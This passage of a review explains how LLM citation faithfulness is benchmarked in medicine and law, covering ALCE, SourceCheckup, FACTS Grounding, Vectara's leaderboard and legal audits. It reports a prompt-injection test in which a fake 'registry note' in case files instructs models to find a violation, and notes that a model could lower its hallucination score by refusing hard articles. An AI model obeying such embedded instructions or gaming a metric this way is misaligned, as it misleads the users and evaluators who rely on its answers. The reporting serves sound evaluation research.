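- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, it doesn't support the claim alone, and the other citations support the claim without it.
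- The precision of *c* is 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

An answer's citation recall is the average score over its claims, and its citation precision is the average score over its citations. For recall, the entailment model checks each claim against all its cited passages together, because a claim may combine facts from two sources.

The invented Norland guideline can serve as an example. Passage A is the sentence that offers ostrivane 10 mg once daily to adults under 75 with Marlow's disease, unless they are pregnant. Passage B is the sentence that allows 5 mg from the age of 75, and passage C describes how doctors diagnose the disease. A model writes four claims:

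| Claim | Cites | Recall | Citations with precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland advises offering ostrivane 10 mg once daily to adults under 75 with Marlow's disease, unless they are pregnant. | A | 1 | A |
| The daily dose is 10 mg for adults under 75 who aren't pregnant, and doctors can consider 5 mg for older patients. | A, B, C | 1 | A, B |
| Doctors can consider 5 mg once daily from the age of 75, taken with food. | B | 0 | none |
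| Patients need a kidney test every year. | none | 0 | none |

Citation recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. Three of the five citations have a precision of 1, so citation precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. The F1 is 0.55.

When Gao and colleagues had people grade the same kind of output, the automatic grades matched the human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The automatic scores became less reliable when the researchers used them to pick answers. On one dataset, they generated four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. This raised recall from 75.3% to 83.9% by the automatic score, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% by human grading, so about half of the apparent gain was real.

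A system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE scores fluency and correctness as well.

### Credit for partial support

In the example, the third claim's citation scores zero, although passage B confirms the dose and the age. ALCE's entailment model outputs only yes or no, so it can't detect partial support, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

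*MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Recall still requires full support, but any grade above 0 counts towards precision. Under these rules the example's recall stays at 0.50, while its precision rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Wang and colleagues justify the middle grade with an earlier finding that evidence only partially supported 62.4% of claims in medical fact-checking.

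Scores for real outputs can shift even more when the scoring rules change. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's metric and with its own. GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision was 39.5% under ALCE's metric and 72.3% under the paper's, while recall changed little (23.7% and 26.1%). A citation precision score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule.

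The same caution applies to two medical evaluations that seem to disagree. Both used biomedical questions from BioASQ and sources from PubMed. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o wrote its answers first, and a search tool then attached three documents to each statement. Citation recall was 79.7% and precision was 81.0%. In *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026), four models searched first and wrote their own citations. Only 27% to 41% of the pairs of sentences and citations were supported, according to an entailment model.

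The gap doesn't mean that GPT-4o was twice as good, because the models, the graders and the treatment of partial support all differed. The search tool added GPT-4o's citations after the answers were written, so the citations couldn't have influenced them. In Wallat and colleagues' terms, the citations may be correct but can't be faithful.

Ma and colleagues also gave their models the documents that BioASQ's experts had marked as relevant. This improved the answers but did not improve the citations much. Better search can't fix citation problems that arise while the model is writing.

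### SourceCheckup and the difference between claims and answers

Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, a pipeline that audits the web sources models cite for medical answers. They collected 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's patient website, the doctors' reference work UpToDate, and the Reddit medical question forum r/AskDocs. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. A doctor spot-checked 100 of the questions and found that all fitted their page and had an answer.

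Three doctors then graded 284 pairs of claims and sources. GPT-4's verdicts matched the doctors' majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while two doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is more stable than one doctor's. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another (83% to 88%).

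The researchers queried the models in January 2024, so the scores are now history:

| Model | Links that worked | Claims supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search almost eliminated dead links, but nearly a third of the claims still had no support. Doctors checked 110 of the pairs that the judge had marked as unsupported for this model and confirmed 105.

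An answer is fully supported only if every claim in it is, so longer answers are less likely to qualify. GPT-4 with web search made about six claims per answer. If each claim had an independent 69.4% chance of being supported, only about 10% of the answers would have been fully supported. The actual figure was 54.3%, so the unsupported claims must have been concentrated in certain answers. One reason is that more than 20% of the answers gave no sources, even though the prompt asked for them. If those answers were of average length, they account for about two-thirds of the unsupported claims. Answers that did give sources were therefore better supported than the table suggests.

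How well the sources supported an answer also depended on the kind of question. When GPT-4 with web search answered questions drawn from Mayo Clinic pages, its cited sources fully supported close to 80% of the answers, compared with only around 30% for questions from Reddit. The Reddit questions were more open-ended and often needed several sources.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated seven models on 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of claims and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of claims lacked support and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported, which was similar to the results for GPT-4 a year earlier.

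### From a link to a quotation

A supported claim can still take a long time to verify if the citation leads to a whole web page. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) required models to attach a short verbatim quotation to every claim, so that a clinician could check the claim without opening another document.

The researchers used four American guidelines, on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions from each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. Of each three, one asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the relevant guideline sections once for each question, and all fourteen models received the same sections, so differences between the models don't come from the choice of sections.

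Each claim then went through up to three checks, stopping at the first one it failed. A program checked whether the claim had a citation, then whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle. Finally, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the quotation supported every point of the claim. The percentages below are shares of all of a model's claims, including those that failed an earlier check.

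| Claims remaining | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 536 | 658 |
| With a citation | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| With a verbatim quotation | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| At least partially supported | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| Fully supported | 75.6% | 37.1% |

The two models perform almost equally until the last stage. Every quotation that Claude Opus 5 produced passed the verbatim check, but most of its claims included something the quotation didn't cover. In one answer, it wrote that a woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose, but not the 12-week start.

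No model did well enough for a clinician to stop checking. The share of fully supported claims ranged from 13.2% for GPT-4.1-mini to 78.3% for GPT-5-mini. Three of the small models lost many claims before the last stage. For instance, only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed the verbatim check. The questions were relatively easy, because each came from a subsection that contained the answer.

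### Badly chosen evidence or unsupported claims?

A claim that goes beyond its quotation may still come from the guideline. In the aspirin example, the starting date could be in the next sentence. To find out how often this happened, Zhang and colleagues took the partially supported claims in which the model had added something to the quotation. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash all the guideline sections the model had read and asked it to copy out passages that support the whole claim. A program then confirmed that these passages appeared in the guidelines.

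The search found evidence for 316 of the 345 claims of this kind from Claude Opus 5. Together with the 244 fully supported claims, that makes 560 of 658, or 85.1%. For GPT-5.4, the same search raised the share of supported claims from 75.6% to 92.7%. The gap between the models shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 7.6, so most of the original gap came from the choice of quotations rather than from claims without a basis in the guidelines.

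The 98 remaining claims from Claude Opus 5 are more worrying. In 54, the model overstated a point that the quotation did make, usually by making a recommendation sound stronger, as when "may consider" becomes "should". Another 31 added something for which the search found no evidence, and 13 had no verbatim quotation. A longer quotation would not fix an overstated recommendation, and NICE uses "offer" and "consider" to show how strong its advice is.

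The 85.1% figure depends on the search being accurate, and there is less evidence for its accuracy than for that of the other stages. The program checked only that the passages were genuine, and DeepSeek V4 Flash alone decided whether they supported the claim. It found evidence for 87% to 98% of such claims from every model, weak or strong. This could mean that models rarely invent clinical advice when they are given the guideline, or that the search was too lenient. Running the search on claims with no basis in the guidelines would help distinguish these explanations.

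The quotations were poor partly because the original prompt asked for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes", the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4, still leaving a wide gap between them. Some of this increase is probably chance, because the original run was the lowest of three for both models. Measured from the three-run averages of 41.2% and 78.4%, the gains are about 13 and 10 points.

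### How far to trust the judge

To validate the judge, Zhang and colleagues drew 70 claims with their quotations, of which the judge had rated 30 fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. Two of the paper's authors graded the claims without seeing the judge's ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.858 between the judge and one author, 0.810 between the judge and the other, and 0.853 between the two authors.

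Most of the disagreements arose because the judge was a little too strict. Both annotators confirmed all 30 of the claims that the judge had called fully supported, but they also rated as fully supported four or five of the 30 that it had called partially supported. The judge had been instructed to err towards strictness in cases of real doubt. The published rates of full support are therefore probably somewhat low. Researchers can correct for such errors statistically, but if the judge made this mistake equally often for both models, the corrected rates would still be below 50% for Claude Opus 5 and near 79% for GPT-5.4.

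Using another judge changes the scores more than the ranking. The shares below cover only claims with a verbatim quotation, so they are slightly higher than those in the funnel.

| Judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.9% | 37.8% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3% | 38.9% | 67.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 64.1% | 29.6% | 53.6% |

The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 holds whichever judge is used. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score varies by 20 points between judges, so its 73.5% depends on the judge as well as the model.

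Agreement between graders also can't reveal a problem with the material they were all given. The judge received the question, the claim and the quotation, but not the text around the quotation. Suppose a model omits the Norland guideline's exception for pregnancy and ends its quotation just before "unless they are pregnant". The claim has a citation, the quotation is verbatim, and it supports every word of the claim. The answer would pass every stage of the funnel, even though it could harm a patient. The judge could catch the omission only if it also received the rest of the recommendation.

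### What counts as a claim

Zhang and colleagues counted each sentence as one claim, so a single unsupported detail made the whole sentence fail. This puts models that write long sentences at a disadvantage. More than half of the quoted claims from Claude Opus 5 had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of those from GPT-5.4.

| Length of claim | Fully supported, GPT-5.4 | Fully supported, Claude Opus 5 |
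|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 81.0% | 59.3% |
| 25 to 34 words | 76.4% | 42.6% |
| 35 words or more | 72.1% | 28.1% |

If Claude Opus 5 had kept its support rate in each row but written claims as short as those of GPT-5.4, about 45% of its claims would have been fully supported instead of 37.8%. Length therefore explains roughly 7 points of the 39-percentage-point gap between the two models.

Splitting answers into smaller claims would reduce the effect further. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) divides biomedical answers into atomic claims, meaning statements too small to split again. The aspirin sentence would become several claims, and only the one about the starting date would fail. But if a program splits "offer 10 mg to adults under 75, unless they are pregnant" into a claim about the dose and a claim about pregnancy, the dose claim loses its exception, and the grader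 may mark a sound answer wrong.

Ji and colleagues also combine the entailment score with a check against a knowledge graph, a database of relations between things such as drugs and diseases. This can help catch dangerous errors, but the combined score mixes faithfulness with correctness. The graph check could raise a true claim's score even if the retrieved text doesn't support the claim.

Not every sentence contains a claim, so Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash to filter out greetings, fragments, background remarks and refusals. The filter determines the denominator of every score. It kept nearly all the sentences from most models, including 536 of 549 from GPT-5.4, but only 345 of 792 from Claude Haiku 4.5. That model often included quotations in its sentences, and little text was left after the program removed the citations. Its 86 fully supported claims are 24.9% of the claims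 that passed the filter and 10.9% of all its sentences. It is unclear which percentage is the better measure, because some of the discarded sentences may have contained advice that a reader would act on.

Declining to answer also doesn't lower a model's score, because refusals don't count as claims. A model could therefore score well while leaving most questions unanswered, which is another reason to report the number of claims alongside the percentage.

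### How far a citation reaches

When a citation comes at the end of a paragraph, a reader may take it to cover the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. Zhang and colleagues counted each citation as covering only the nearest claim before it. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so only 49.6% of its claims counted as cited. When the researchers counted each citation as covering the five claims before it, the figure rose to 86.3%. Claude Opus 5's figure rose only from 98.0% to 98.3%, because it already cited nearly every sentence.

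The narrow rule suited this experiment because the prompt had told models to cite each claim. On ordinary chatbot answers, it would count many properly sourced paragraphs as uncited. SourceCheckup's rule avoids this problem by accepting any source in the answer as support for any claim. However, it also credits a claim when the supporting source is attached to a different sentence, where a reader might never look for it.

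### Which grader works on legal answers

Most studies that score answers this way are medical, but *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) compared fourteen checkers on answers about American law. The researchers, from the information company Thomson Reuters, started with answers that legal professionals had confirmed against the retrieved sources, then used GPT-4o to create subtly altered, faulty versions. One correct answer stated that the duty to preserve evidence ends when the case is resolved or when the party no longer reasonably expects litigation. In the altered version, the duty ends when the party files a motion to dismiss.

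Each checker had to decide whether a whole answer was grounded. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for grounded answers and the F1 for ungrounded ones. These are some of the results on the 316 test answers:

| Checker | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extracting claims and then comparing them | 0.774 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.755 |
| Entailment-type model trained on legal examples | 0.615 |
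| Best ready-made entailment-type model | 0.600 |
| Similarity of meaning between sentences | 0.493 |
| Overlap of character sequences | 0.379 |

Measures of similarity failed because an altered sentence still resembles its source. The language models did much better, but splitting answers into claims added little. The claim-based checker took 26.1 seconds per answer, compared with 2.2 seconds for GPT-4o, and its advantage in accuracy amounted to about four of the 316 answers. Two versions of another claim-based checker, RefChecker, did no better than chance. The models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current checkers, but they show that dividing an answer into claims doesn't guarantee a better verdict on the whole answer.

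The best checker also missed some kinds of error more than others. On the development data, it misclassified 12 of 59 answers with factual inaccuracies and two of the three with misused legal terms. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, and two language models assigned the error types. Still, a misused term can change the meaning of a legal answer even if nearly all its words stay the same.

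## Experiments that supply the source to the model

In a source-supplied test, every model reads the same text, so a failed search can't have caused an unsupported statement. The guideline answers that Zhang and colleagues scored, each with a quotation attached, came from such an experiment.

Working from a supplied text is a different ability from remembering facts. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models on both. One part of their test asks short factual questions closed-book. Another, FACTS Grounding, gives the model a document and checks a long answer against it. Four of the models show how far the two can diverge:

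| Model | Questions from memory | Answers from a supplied document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 69.0% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 62.1% |

The two numbers in each row come from different tasks, so comparing them means little, but the order of the models in each column is informative. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash when answering from memory, but far lower when given the documents. A closed-book score is therefore of little use for choosing a model to answer from guidelines.

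### Counting summaries with unsupported statements

The simplest experiment is to have a model summarise a text, then to check whether everything in the summary comes from that text. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, has ranked models this way on a public leaderboard since 2023. The current version uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects including medicine and law, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Under the prompt's rules, the model must use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. If it can't summarise the text, it must reply with a set sentence.

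Vectara's detector, HHEM, compares each summary with its article and returns a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 ÷ articles the model summarised

This calculation excludes refusals, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate and omits models that answer less than 95% of the time from its main ranking. A model could still improve its score slightly by refusing. Suppose it summarises 7,700 articles and the detector flags 770 summaries, a flag rate of 10%. If it had declined 300 hard articles that produced 150 of those flags, its flag rate would be 620 ÷ 7,400, or 8.4%, and its answer rate would still be 96%.

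When this version launched in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Several much more capable models had higher rates, including Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all above 10%. Each summary gets a single verdict regardless of length, so Vectara lists average summary lengths alongside the rates.

Rates this low also depend heavily on the detector. If HHEM wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, a model that made no mistakes would score about the same as the leader. Outsiders can't easily check how often HHEM makes this error, because the articles are private and, as Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* explains, the leaderboard uses the commercial version of HHEM rather than the open one.

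*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, an alternative built by Vectara's own researchers. FaithJudge is an LLM judge that is given examples of hallucinations marked by people before it grades a new output. The researchers tested it on FaithBench, a set of human-labelled summaries that is harder than ordinary material because it focuses on cases where automatic detectors gave conflicting results. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84%. Adding examples to the prompt made the judge noticeably more sensitive and reduced its specificity only slightly. The comparison is no longer fair with ten examples, because the prompt then includes the human annotations for the summary being graded.

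The FaithJudge leaderboard also covers question answering and writing text from structured data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85%. These rates may be somewhat low, because the judge flagged fewer hallucinations on FaithBench than the human annotators. Newer models have since replaced all the models listed.

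### FACTS Grounding and its judges

FACTS Grounding requires longer answers to more varied requests. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each containing a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. In one, the document covers a federal spending rule that limits prosecutions over medical marijuana, and the user asks what the First Circuit, a US appeals court, concluded. In another, the user asks for the results of a study of pregnancies in women over 40.

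The current version, from December 2025, keeps these prompts but uses new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge passes or fails the whole answer, and a single ungrounded claim fails it. The judges also fail answers that avoid the request, even if the document supports them. For example, a user might ask for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and be told only that it is clean but has some challenges. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

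Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below its predecessor, GPT-5. The leader on the first version, a year earlier, scored 83.6%, but the two years' scores can't be compared because the judges changed.

Cheng and colleagues checked the judges against human ratings of 320 answers. They publish precision and recall for grounded answers, and those percentages imply the following counts:

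| Judge | Ungrounded answers it failed | Grounded answers it passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 183 of 252 (73%) | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 210 of 252 (83%) | 0.66 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted half of the ungrounded answers, and GPT-5 rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the human raters 79% of the time, more often than either model did, but it would have caught none of the ungrounded answers.

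If the judges made these errors at the same rate for every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would be close to the maximum. A model with no grounded answers would score about 42%, but o3 and o4-mini scored 36.2% and 29.3%. Either the judges' error rates vary from model to model, or many of these two models' answers failed because they didn't address the request. Cheng and colleagues argue that the scores on their tests leave considerable room for progress, but on this test judge error probably accounts for some of the gap between the models' scores and 100%.

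Models also tend to favour their own outputs when judging, which is why Cheng and colleagues use two judges. The top four models all come from Google and OpenAI, the companies that made the judges. But OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini ranked at or near the bottom, so a simple preference for models from the judges' own companies can't explain the ranking.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the four best models on FACTS Grounding, but Vectara's detector flagged more than 10% of their summaries, and Gemini 3 Pro was not in Vectara's top 25. The two leaderboards differ in task, output length, grader and treatment of refusals. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so anyone who calls one model "more faithful" than another needs to name the test.

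### From general documents to statutes and patient records

Both benchmarks include medical and legal documents, but neither requires much medical or legal skill. The FACTS prompt writers were told to avoid requests that need expert knowledge or logical reasoning. Reading a statute often requires both, because a section may depend on a definition in one part of the act and an exception in another. Patient records can also be difficult to interpret, for example when two medication lists conflict. Vectara found higher hallucination rates on longer and more complex articles, and the rates varied by subject. An average over news stories and technical manuals may therefore overstate how faithfully models would report documents in a hospital or a court.

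Counting unsupported statements also misses omissions, such as when a summary of the invented Norland guideline leaves out the exception for pregnancy. The FACTS check for evasive answers wouldn't help much, because an answer with the right dose still addresses the request. To count omissions, someone has to decide what the summary should have contained, and for a patient's record that takes a clinician. Rating the severity of errors takes the same kind of judgement, because otherwise leaving out a penicillin allergy would count the same as leaving out a normal temperature.

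### When an answer draws an inference

Vectara's prompt forbids inference, and the FACTS prompts largely avoid it. People who consult a guideline often want it, though. Suppose a doctor asks Norland's guideline about a patient aged 80, and a model writes three sentences:

- "Norland says to consider 5 mg once daily from the age of 75."
- "Norland is more cautious about treating older patients."
- "Norland lowered the dose because older patients clear the drug slowly."

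A grader can check the sentence about 5 mg against the guideline's wording. The sentence about caution is a fairly good inference from the lower dose and the weaker verb ("consider" instead of "offer"). The explanation about clearing the drug may well be true, but the guideline doesn't mention it. It is hard to decide how strongly a text must point to a conclusion before it counts as support. People who label hallucinations disagree about this too. In FaithBench, agreement was low on the two grey-area labels, "benign" and "questionable".

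CogniBench, a benchmark that covers inferences as well as restatements, deals with this by borrowing standards of proof from law. A civil claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The inference about Norland's caution would probably meet the civil standard. It might not meet the criminal one, since the Board could have chosen 5 mg simply because that dose works just as well in older patients. Two graders could reach opposite verdicts on the sentence without either misreading the guideline, and agreeing on a standard would resolve their disagreement. The stricter standard seems right for a sentence that leads directly to a prescription.

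### Changing what the source says

If a passage agrees with what the model remembers, a right answer doesn't show that the model used the passage. Researchers can find out by changing the text. The benchmark FaithEval does this with unanswerable, inconsistent and counterfactual passages. Applied to Norland's guideline, the changes might look like this:

| Kind of passage | Change to the guideline | Faithful answer |
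|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | The sentence with the adult dose is missing. | The text doesn't give the dose. |
| Inconsistent | One passage gives 10 mg and another gives 20 mg. | The passages disagree. |
| Counterfactual | The dose now reads 40 mg. | The text gives 40 mg. |

When the passage omits the dose or gives contradictory doses, the faithful answer is also the safe one. When the passage is counterfactual, a model that repeats the false 40 mg dose is faithful but could harm the patient, while answering the correct 10 mg from memory counts as unfaithful. A high score on counterfactual passages is therefore reassuring only if the sources the model is given in actual use are sound.

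The best response is probably to report that the text gives 40 mg and warn that this conflicts with the usual dose. Rashkin and colleagues' standard, which is based on what is true "according to the source", allows that answer. A test that only checks for the number 40 would pass the answer with or without the warning, so researchers who want to reward the warning have to score it separately.

Training models to reject surprising passages could also make them reject genuine revisions. A model that remembers the 20 mg dose in Norland's 2019 edition will find the genuine 2026 dose of 10 mg surprising too, and it can't tell from the number alone whether the change is a revision or a forgery. Zeng and colleagues found that even strong models often failed to carry real guideline revisions fully into their recommendations, and training models to distrust surprising passages could easily make this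 worse. An experiment with false passages should give the model evidence that separates forgeries from revisions, such as the document's date and issuer, or at least make clear that the model had no way to detect the change.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether official-looking text in a legal file could influence a model's verdict. They appended a fake "registry note" to the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases, with an instruction to find a violation whatever the facts were. Five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters gave the instructed verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases.

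Those figures exaggerate the note's influence, because a model that would have found a violation anyway also counts as complying. Models changed their verdicts in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases when given the note. Llama-3-8B had both the highest compliance (96.4%) and the fewest changed verdicts (18.5%), so it must have found violations in most cases without the note. Sadhu and colleagues base their main claim on compliance, which they consider more defensible, but the change in verdicts is better evidence of the note's effect.

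The note was also an order, not a false statement of law. To resist it, a model only has to recognise that case facts shouldn't contain instructions, whereas resisting a forged judgment that misdescribed the right to privacy would require the model to know the law or look it up.

### Does the verdict depend on the cited law?

A lawyer who cites an article of a treaty implies that the conclusion depends on it. Wallat and colleagues had already found, using general questions, that a model can cite a document that supports its answer but played no part in producing it. The main experiment in *Cited but Not Consulted* tests for the same problem in legal reasoning by replacing the legal authority in a case with an unrelated one, keeping the facts fixed, and checking whether the model's verdict changes.

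In the paper's example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence. The model first decides whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It then gets the same facts with Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3. The paper calls the share of cases in which the verdict changes "verdict-swap sensitivity".

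Sadhu and colleagues ran versions of this on four datasets, mostly with 30 cases per model:

- For the human rights cases, they swapped the article.
- For US Supreme Court opinions, they swapped the area of law that the model had to confirm or reject, such as criminal procedure or economic activity.
- For non-disclosure agreements, from a dataset called ContractNLI, they swapped the obligation that the contract might contain.
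- For CaseHOLD, in which a model picks a US court's holding from five options, they replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe".

Models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, which isn't very impressive because the prompt told them to name it. Their verdicts changed much less reliably.

A verdict that stays the same can be right, because the facts may violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also examined cases in which the correct answers for the two authorities differ. These are the ranges across models:

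| Task | Verdict changed, main sample | Verdict changed, correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights articles (5 models) | 31.0% to 58.6% | 21.4% to 53.3% |
| Supreme Court areas of law (5 models) | 30.0% to 60.0% | 33.3% to 66.7% |
| Contract obligations (6 models) | 43.3% to 50.0% | 50.0% to 66.7% |

A model that was always right would have changed its verdict in 100% of the cases in the last column. A model that guessed at random between two verdicts would have changed it in about half, and many of the rates are close to that.

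The models may still have considered the authority. When the correct answers differ, an unchanged verdict proves only that one of the two answers was wrong, and a model may have considered Article 3 but misapplied it. Qwen3-8B's results allow a rough check. The model was 88.9% accurate on the main human rights sample. If it had been that accurate with both articles and had made its errors independently, its verdict should have changed in 0.889² + 0.111², or about 80%, of the cases where the answers differ. It changed in 48.1%. So unless the model was much worse at Article 3, it tended to give the same verdict on the same facts whichever article the prompt named. This evidence is only suggestive because each model was tested on just 30 cases.

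Some verdict changes have nothing to do with the law. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts changed. They also replaced the real alternative article with a placeholder that had no legal standing. On the human rights cases, the placeholder changed the two Qwen models' verdicts more often than the real article did (43.3% against 33.3% for the smaller model, and 51.7% against 31.0% for the larger). Swapping the article also changes the question, and the researchers concede that their controls can't fully separate the two effects.

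CaseHOLD avoids that problem because only the name of the precedent changes. The chosen holding changed in 0% to 21.7% of the cases where a program had found a name to replace. This is the lowest sensitivity of the four tasks but also the least worrying, because the rest of the excerpt stayed in place and a competent lawyer could often pick the same holding without knowing the precedent's name.

Larger models didn't reliably do better. Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdict in 76.7% of the Supreme Court cases, the highest rate in the study, but in only 40.0% of the human rights cases, within the range of the smaller models. The study included no leading commercial model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in the systems lawyers now use.

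Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find out when each model's verdict settled, by decoding a provisional verdict from the model's internal activity at the end of every sentence. They never found a verdict that had settled before the model named the authority. But the models usually named it in their opening sentence, and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence, so the method had little chance of detecting a verdict that settled earlier.

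## Expert audits of tools in public use

Experiments that supply the text test the model alone, but lawyers and voters use finished products with their own search tools, hidden instructions and safeguards. In an audit, researchers put questions to such a product from the outside, and qualified people grade its answers. The resulting error rate reflects the whole product, so it is more realistic than a laboratory score but less useful for finding the cause of a failure.

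### How an audit works

1. The researchers choose the questions, preferably before they have seen any tool's answers.
2. They put each question to the product in a fresh session, so that earlier questions can't influence the answer.
3. They save the answer with its citations, the date and the version of the tool.
4. Qualified raters grade the answers using a written rubric.
5. A second rater independently grades at least a sample, and the researchers report how often the two agree.

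An audit's result can depend as much on the rubric as on the tool. Suppose a guideline recommends a dose of 10 mg, with an exception for pregnancy, and a chatbot reports the dose but leaves out the exception. The answer would count as correct under one rubric because the dose is right, incomplete under another, and dangerous under a third.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

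The best-known audit in law is *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, which the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published in 2025. They tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three tools search a legal database before they answer. The researchers compared them with GPT-4, which had no such database.

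The researchers registered their 202 questions before testing. Some were general research questions, such as those in bar examinations. Others depended on jurisdiction or date, for example where courts disagree or have recently changed the law. A third group asked for simple facts about cases. A fourth contained false premises, such as a question about why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, when she had in fact joined the majority.

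Raters judged separately whether each answer was correct and whether its citations supported it. An answer counted as accurate only if it passed both tests. It counted as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it cited a real source that didn't support what it said. Refusals, and correct answers without a supporting citation, counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
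|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but when incomplete answers are excluded, the rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI and nearly 50% for Ask Practical Law AI. The overall rate also combines false statements of law with true statements that have unsuitable citations, so a law firm can't use it to predict which kind of mistake to expect. A lawyer who relies on a false statement can lose a case, while an unsuitable citation may only take an extra hour of research to fix, unless the lawyer files it unchecked.

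Another rater graded a sample of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.77, which implies that about 37% agreement would be expected by chance. The agreement is good, but the grades still differed on about one answer in seven, which could move a tool's rate by a few points.

Both vendors objected. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and it said this meant that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues reply that a link to a real case is little use if the case doesn't support the claim. They are clearly right on this point, since a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" will expect more than a working link.

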